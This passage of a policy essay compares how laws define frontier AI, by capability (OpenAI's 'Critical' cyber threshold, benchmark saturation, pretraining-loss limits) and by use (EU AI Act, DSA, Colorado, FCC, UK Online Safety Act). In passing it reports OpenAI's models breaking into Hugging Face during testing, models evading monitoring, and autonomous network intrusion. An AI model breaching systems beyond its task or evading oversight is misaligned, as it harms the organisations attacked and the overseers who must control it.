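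The clause compared new models with a 2024 model trained on more than 10^26 operations, but by outside estimates nobody released one that large until February 2025. A developer in 2026 would have had to guess how a hypothetical 2024 model would score, perhaps on benchmarks written since then. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the clause with the $100 million cost test. With that test, the bill's scope would have narrowed over time instead of widening.

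Article 3(64) of the European Union's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation cites this as an example for Congress, which it wants to order a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. But a definition based on dangerous capabilities keeps covering a model that can help someone build a weapon, while Article 3(64) taken alone would stop covering that model once its rivals had moved far enough ahead.

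It can also be hard to know which models are the most advanced. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts. If unreleased models count, a company cannot tell whether its own model matches them unless its rivals publish their results.

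Companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Each describes dangerous abilities and commits the company to precautions when a model acquires one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity as covering a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover and exploit new security flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

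The wording of that threshold is fixed, but which models meet it depends on how good defences are. If defenders use AI to repair their systems, a model that meets the threshold in 2026 might not meet it in 2028. That seems right, since the model would be less dangerous. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

| Definition | Level of ability | As models improve |
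|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "High levels of performance" at dangerous tasks | Stays fixed |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | "Similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model above 10^26 | Stays fixed, while the compute needed to reach it falls |
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | Rises |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold | Exploiting "many well-protected systems" unaided | Stays fixed in wording, but rises if defences improve |

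### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in practice

Astra, which OpenAI later sold as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach the threshold. In early August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model and was pausing work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It acted before it was sure, which is sensible when a test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

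On 18 August OpenAI described its precautions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The reasons it gave were the Hugging Face hack in July and, separately, early evidence about Astra. It planned to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing required.

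After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, as "High". According to a Korean summary of the announcement, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Critical model, unlike a High one, needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September, about a month after the pause. Crossing the threshold therefore led to more safeguards and a short delay, but did not prevent the release.

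Outside evidence followed in December from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Working with a security firm, the institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Result on Zero Energy | Median time and cost |
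|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute concluded that the figures support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

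An outside test separated the High model from the Critical ones exactly as OpenAI had, which suggests that the threshold marks a real difference. But the test used a single simulated network rather than "many well-protected systems", nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company, because the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. Testing without safeguards is the right way to apply a capability definition, as it would have been under Biden's order, because someone may steal the model or get around its protections.

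OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the consequence of crossing it and ran the tests. It began rewriting the framework in August while still assessing Astra. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but a company can change its own framework whenever a threshold becomes inconvenient, without the public process a legislature must follow to amend a statute.

### Tests that models outgrow

Officials can apply a capability definition only by testing models, and models have been saturating tests within months. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which of them is better or by how much.

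The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 was useful for only a short time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

Cyber tests have also quickly become less useful for comparing the best models. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of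 Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that undefended test networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. A later version of Mythos then solved another of the institute's networks, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, according to The Decoder. The Zero Energy range was meant to be much harder, but even on first use it separated the two Astra models only by time and cost, not by success rate. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

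METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, has the best-known general measure. It times people on a large set of software tasks and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the measure was close to its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

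If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, the test could not have settled whether Opus 4.6 met it, because the model could have been well below 24 hours or at nearly three times that level. In January, Cotra predicted that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she expected more than 100 hours and doubted that the concept still made sense for projects lasting weeks, which teams usually divide into smaller tasks.

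Two reanalyses show that the scale is uneven and uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changes the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the rate at which time horizons double by less than 10 per cent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. That is reassuring for forecasters, who need the trend, but not for regulators, who have to decide whether a particular model is over a threshold.

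METR released an updated measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities had also become harder to measure. Some of the new tasks need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So tests can still measure some abilities without hitting a ceiling, but people have to score the answers, which is slower and easier to dispute in court.

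Saturation is a bigger problem for definitions like Article 3(64), which compare a model with the best ones, than for fixed lists of dangerous tasks. A comparison needs a test that can rank the leading models, and a saturated test can't. A fixed list needs only a test about as hard as the tasks on it, and a perfect score on that test clearly shows that the model can do them. If the test is easier than the tasks, a perfect score doesn't settle the question. A model that gets full marks on an undefended network may or may not be able to attack a defended one, and regulators can't rule it out, just as OpenAI couldn't in August. The definition then covers too much if regulators treat every such model as dangerous, and too little if they wait for proof.

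### When to test, how hard, and who does it

Nobody can test a model until it exists, so regulators can use a capability definition to control a model's release much more easily than its development. But some of the danger comes before release, as the Hugging Face hack showed. Partly for this reason, each government that wrote a capability definition put a compute figure beside it. The US federal government and California used 10^26, and the EU used 10^25 as a presumption.

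Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. In its April tests, the AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 70.3 or 100 per cent depending on the setup. A law that sets a threshold score has to specify the token limit and the tools, or developers could choose the conditions that suit them. A law based on what a model could do under the best conditions is closer to the real concern, but someone may find a better setup after officials have cleared the model. Biden's order took this second approach with the words "could be easily modified to exhibit".

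Testers need the cooperation of the companies they test. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free use of them. It also advises the European AI Office. Depending on companies for access does not make METR's findings wrong, and it has published criticism of these companies, but a company that dislikes the results could stop cooperating unless a law obliges it to continue. Applying Article 3(64) requires access to more than one company's models, because the article compares models across the industry. When the AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results, it had tested only OpenAI's models and expected to test other companies' models later (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

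### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed a measure that falls between compute and capability. Large language models learn in two main stages. Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches them to solve problems and write code.

Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training worked. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.7, perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

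On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity would let developers compare models even if AI did much of the building. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be.

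Such a limit might also gain little time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, and less than seven weeks at the new one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures. He welcomed the proposal but gave three objections to loss as the basis for a limit:

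- **It misses the second stage of training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Developers could evade it cheaply.** A change in training methods could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.
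- **It would push developers towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of teaching a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The scores and the last two objections appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan also proposed tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

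The first objection is the best supported, and it also applies to training rules that cover only pretraining. Nicholas Caputo had argued in February 2025, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), that laws built around the scale of pretraining would come under strain as companies turned to other methods. But the objection is to using loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal included "other measurements". He had named the same weakness himself, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the distance between loss and any specific danger, and uncertainty about how low loss can go.

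Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrated the second objection with an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable. But it would give a probability of zero to every word containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and any limit would permit it. Although an auditor would notice that trick, detecting subtler ones would take experts who could read the training code and briefly retrain a suspicious model to reveal hidden capabilities.

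Even without cheating, companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. The later pieces of a word are easy to guess, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower and its models look closer to any limit. This gave Anthropic a reason to dislike a simple limit, but an outside body could fix the problem by testing every model on the same text and measuring loss per character.

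Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep finding better training methods during the pause without using them, and then improve their models very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. They still favour the proposal, provided that an independent body judges compliance, because it would slow progress for a time and developers could add other limits later. That is reasonable for a voluntary agreement that its members can revise, but a statute with a loss limit would be harder to correct.

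A legal definition based on loss would fix the main fault of compute thresholds, because an efficient developer's model would have a low loss however few operations it took to train. This would include the Claude models that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says stayed under 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心. But loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* produced much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

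### Models that nobody understands yet

Pachocki's proposal would lift each limit once people's understanding had improved enough. The Institute for Law & AI suggests building that idea into the definition itself. An "epistemic" definition would cover models whose abilities and risks regulators do not yet understand. This fits the word "frontier" well. It also helps to explain the 10^26 threshold, since no model had reached it in 2023 and the abilities and risks of any model above it would have been unknown.

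Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on the list is "new", and a company needs the agency's clearance to manufacture it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. A similar law for AI would cover each unfamiliar model until regulators had studied it, so its scope would change without an amendment.

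The comparison with chemicals has two weaknesses. First, a chemical has a fixed structure, so an official can check whether it is on the list. But a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, and it is unclear how much change would make it a new model. Second, familiar things can also be dangerous, as many listed chemicals are. An epistemic definition covers only unfamiliar models, so it would stop covering a model once regulators knew the model could help someone make a weapon. Another rule, such as a list of dangerous tasks, would then have to cover that model.

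The Institute accepts that such a definition would be hard to apply. A legislature would have to choose a proxy for unknown abilities, which might again be compute, or let a regulator decide which models people understood well enough. The regulator would then depend on the same tests that models keep outgrowing. But regulators would have less need to prove how capable a model was, because their uncertainty would be a reason to cover it. That makes the definition more robust than one based on a score, though it also gives officials a great deal of discretion.

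### The dates

| Wording | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | None by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order | Not needed |
| High-impact capabilities: AI Act, Article 3(64) | June 2024 | None documented by early December 2026 | Not needed |
| "Critical" cyber capability: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | None clear, though OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 | Not needed so far |

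| Test | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | March 2025 | March 2026: nearly saturated | November 2026, in part, by METR with longer tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | November 2026: full marks on an adapted setup | Not repaired |
| Zero Energy | By November 2026 | On first use: both Astra models succeeded in every completed run | Not repaired |

SB 1047's equivalence clause has no dates because it never became law. The tests lasted a year at most, while the wording has lasted up to two and a half years without a clear failure. The wording has faced fewer hard cases, however. Nobody is known to have used Article 3(64) to designate a model, and the executive order's list was never used to settle a disputed case. Only OpenAI's threshold has been used to classify real models, and OpenAI applied it itself.

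## Definitions based on how a system is used

A definition based on use, unlike one based on capability, doesn't require testing the model. A law on hiring software covers a program that ranks job applicants whether it runs on a frontier model or on a few hundred lines of statistical code.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act regulates most AI systems by use, and attaches the heaviest duties to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under product safety law, it is high-risk if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

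The EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses, grouped by area. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides whether somebody gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and advertising. A program sold to rank job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. A program that only puts CVs into a standard layout can qualify for an exemption in Article 6 for systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. The exemption also covers some programs that polish work a person has already finished or prepare material for a human decision. It never covers profiling, which means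 automatically evaluating people's characteristics, so the ranking program could not qualify.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act if they carry at least as much risk as those already there, and it can remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. But it can add uses only within the eight areas already listed, so a ninth area would need new legislation.

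### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and its main rule for chatbots was that people should know they were talking to a machine. The drafters assumed that a provider would know what its system was for.

Governments noticed the difficulty before the public did. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, circulated a draft under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the law. Anyone who adapted one for a high-risk use would take on the provider's duties. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 would apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, unless the provider excluded all such uses in its instructions.

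OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people were using one product to write essays, draft contracts and ask about their health, and the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position on the AI Act. Early in 2023, the Parliament's lead negotiators considered adding systems that write complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. That would have covered ChatGPT within the Act's existing design, but it would also have applied the same rules to writing a birthday poem as to checking someone's credit.

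In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place separate duties on developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and wanted codes of conduct instead. The December 2023 agreement on the AI Act included a chapter on general-purpose models, with a tier for those posing systemic risk.

The gap was therefore known before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made a weak solution hard to defend. The Council's exclusion clause would have let a developer escape the regime by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms, even while its customers kept using the system to sort CVs. The new chapter filled the gap by adding a second set of rules based on the model, and left the list of uses largely unchanged.

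### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They depended on technical standards, because a provider that follows an official standard counts as complying with the corresponding rule. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the AI Act standards by October 2026.

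The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved it in June, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the Annex III rules were due to start.

The regulation also changed the definition of "safety component". The 2024 text covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not define "safety function". Under the new text, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks". According to the preamble, this excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance.

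The definition of a safety component matters for both routes, since Annex III also uses it for critical infrastructure. The change is narrower than the preamble suggests, because the second half of the definition remains. A system sold as a convenience is still a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise the treatment of machinery, using the example of a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Other regulated products have to wait until the same date, but the protection for hospital patients, for example, is already in the Act, while forklift drivers'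 protection depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls most of the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Raposo objects that the standards are supposed to work across sectors as different as healthcare, education and policing, and that a standard suited to healthcare may mean little in the other two. This is a good criticism of a law that sorts systems by use and then applies much the same requirements to all of them. The amendments did not address it, and the preamble describes no change to the eight areas of Annex III. Leaving the list unchanged is easier to defend than leaving the standards problem unsolved, because nobody has yet had to comply with the list and there is little evidence about which entries are wrong.

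Legislators did make one change to the Act's other list of uses, the practices it bans outright. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In early January 2026 users of the social network X were getting its chatbot Grok to undress photographs of real women. Grok was a general-purpose product, so a ban on systems *intended* for this would have missed it. The new ban also covers a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban is still defined by use, but a provider can no longer avoid it by describing its product differently.

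### Colorado's two statutes

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. SB 24-205 defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. These decisions covered education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The law required developers and the companies using the systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

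The Act expressly excluded from its definition chatbots that answered questions in ordinary language, if their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An exempt chatbot could therefore become covered when a landlord asked it to choose between two tenants.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations about the burden on companies and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which concerns automated decision-making technology. The Center for Data Innovation groups the new statute with laws that "attach to how people use a system, rather than how they build it". Colorado therefore kept the use-based approach, and the pressure to rewrite the Act came from its cost to companies, not from a new kind of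 model that didn't fit its definition.

### AI voices under a telephone law

Legislators wrote these laws with AI in mind. Officials have also had to decide whether chatbots and synthetic media fall under older laws based on how people use a technology.

The easiest case concerned the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which Congress passed to control automated sales calls. The Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, but it does not define "artificial". In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into what AI meant for such calls.

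Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

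There is a strong argument that a cloned voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, because the Act contrasts artificial and recorded voices with a live person speaking, and a cloned voice has no live person behind it. Callers might have argued that an AI able to hold a conversation is equivalent to a live agent, but the FCC refused to make an exception for such systems. Since *Loper Bright*, courts need not defer to the FCC's reading, but a judge looking for the best meaning of "artificial" would probably agree with it.

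The ruling covers only telephone calls. The Act does not apply to the same recording posted on a social network, or to a cloned voice in a video advertisement. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a live caller who uses software to sound like someone else. The FCC's rules also allow a few non-commercial calls to home landlines without consent, which can include political calls. When the FCC fined Kramer $6 million later that year, it relied on a different law that bans falsifying the number a call comes from.

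### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Act's definition of a search engine as "an intermediary service" that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format" in which they can find related information.

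OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024 and must report how many people in the EU use it. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reported | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of October 2024 | 11.2 million |
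| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| At designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The number passed the threshold in 2025, and that October the Commission confirmed it was considering designation. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, the first generative AI service in the class. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks to elections, children, mental health and fundamental rights, pay for independent audits and open its data to approved researchers. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

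The case that ChatGPT fits the DSA's definition of a search engine rests on the words "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the decision, argued that the definition does not require a list of links, so a service that reads websites and writes a summary can be a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that ChatGPT could search "in principle, all websites" once it had web access, and that OpenAI had already accepted the ordinary duties of a search engine.

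The term "intermediary service" is harder to apply, because an intermediary handles information that other people provide, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. *Searching for Answers* argues that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback at their request. But that argument would make nearly every website with user accounts a host, since nearly all of them store something for their users. A better argument is that an answer based on a web search passes on what other people published, even if the wording is new.

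The free-expression scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Barata wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even when those answers start from a search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It thus avoided putting the whole product in a single category, as the FCC had done with cable internet in 2002, but it created a boundary between ChatGPT's search features and its other features.

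Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election. It may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, although that conversation could mislead the voter more. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Act may cover such conversations too, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. Their reading suits the purpose of the law better, but no court has ruled on it.

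The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT an online platform, like a social network. ChatGPT looks a little like one because users can publish their own customised versions for others. Stan argues that this label would have helped OpenAI, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post, and the label would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's content. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the definition of a search engine also starts with the word "intermediary".

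The user threshold is likely to last longer than a compute threshold because it measures reach directly and the Commission can adjust it if the EU's population changes. The user count is weaker because OpenAI reports only people who use search, so the total depends partly on how often ChatGPT searches the web instead of answering from its training. A chatbot with 100 million users but no web access would not count as a search engine.

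### Chatbots under Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, but organised it around older kinds of service. It covers user-to-user services, where people can see what others post, and search services. It also requires sites that publish pornography to check visitors' ages.

In the autumn of 2024 journalists found chatbots on Character.AI that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. In November Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, published an open letter explaining when the Act covers chatbots. Character.AI is a user-to-user service because its users make characters for other users to talk to, and the Act treats what a user's bot writes as user content. A chatbot that searches several websites or databases is a search service. This test is wider than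 the EU's, under which a search engine must in principle search all websites. Services whose chatbots produce pornography must check users' ages.

These readings follow the text closely. They exclude a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search and does not produce pornography. They cover a companion app whose users design the characters, but may not cover one with a single character written by the company, even though a 13-year-old is in the same danger if either app's character encourages them to stop eating.

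Grok exposed this gap in January 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where people were sharing the images, but said the way the Act applies to chatbots prevented it from investigating how Grok's separate app created them. In February the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

### Uses without users, and models without uses

The strongest argument for use-based categories is that uses change more slowly than models. The eight areas in the 2021 proposal are essentially the eight in the Act, although the models of 2021 are now obsolete. Employers will still be choosing between job applicants in 2036. Similarly, the word "artificial" in a 1991 law also covered a kind of voice that no one could have synthesised when the law was written.

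But a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Suppose a manager pastes fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot's developer never intended it for recruitment, and its terms may forbid it. Under the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The manager therefore becomes responsible for checking training data they have never seen. The Omnibus made developers responsible for foreseeable misuse in the case of sexual images, but not for the uses in Annex III.

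Use-based duties also depend on users being willing to comply. An employer has a reputation to protect, and a regulator can find and inspect it. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is already breaking the law and will not comply with a duty to assess the risks first. Preventing such an attack depends on what the developer does before the criminal gets access to the model.

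Use-based definitions also miss harm that occurs before anyone uses a product. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Using an unreleased model to speed up a company's own AI research is not on the Annex III list either.

Defenders of the approach reply that most of the harm AI does now comes from how it is used. People lose jobs and loans to biased scoring, or money to scams that use cloned voices, and the tools responsible are often cheap. The fake Biden recording did not need a frontier model, so a compute threshold set for frontier models would not have covered the tool that made it. A threshold low enough to cover that tool would also cover thousands of harmless models.

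That reply is right about fraud, discrimination and abuse, and it explains why frontier laws cannot replace use-based ones. It is much less persuasive about rare disasters. Few have happened so far, but that is weak evidence about models that can now take over a well-protected network, and a law that applies only once a model is put to a covered use would come too late for a model that escapes during testing.

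### The dates

| Text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, based on uses | April 2021, as a proposal | November 2021: Council draft has to address general-purpose systems | June 2024, by EU legislators |
| AI Act: Annex III | June 2024 | None documented; applies from December 2027 | Not needed so far |
| AI Act: "safety component" | June 2024 | By July 2026: legislators call it unclear | July 2026, by EU legislators |
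| AI Act: banned practices | June 2024 | January 2026: Grok's sexual images | July 2026, by EU legislators; applies from December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | None documented | Replaced in 2026 |
| US telephone law: "artificial" voice | December 1991 | November 2023: FCC asks how AI fits | February 2024, by the FCC |
| Digital Services Act: "search engine" | October 2022 | October 2025: Commission considers whether ChatGPT fits | August 2026, in part, by the Commission |
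| Online Safety Act: types of service | October 2023 | January 2026: Grok's separate app is outside | Government promised a change in February 2026 |

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's test depends only on whether a call uses an artificial voice. Almost 32 years passed before anyone questioned what the law covered, and the FCC settled the question in about three months. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act are also based on use, but their coverage came into question after three years and a little over two years, respectively. They classify the kind of service a company runs, and chatbots changed the kinds of service companies run within weeks of the first law and before the second.

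The 2021 proposal has the shortest time to misfit in this group, seven months, but it was a draft and harmed nobody while legislators corrected it. Annex III has no misfit, partly because it has not been tested. Its first real test will come after December 2027, more than six years after the Commission drew up the list.
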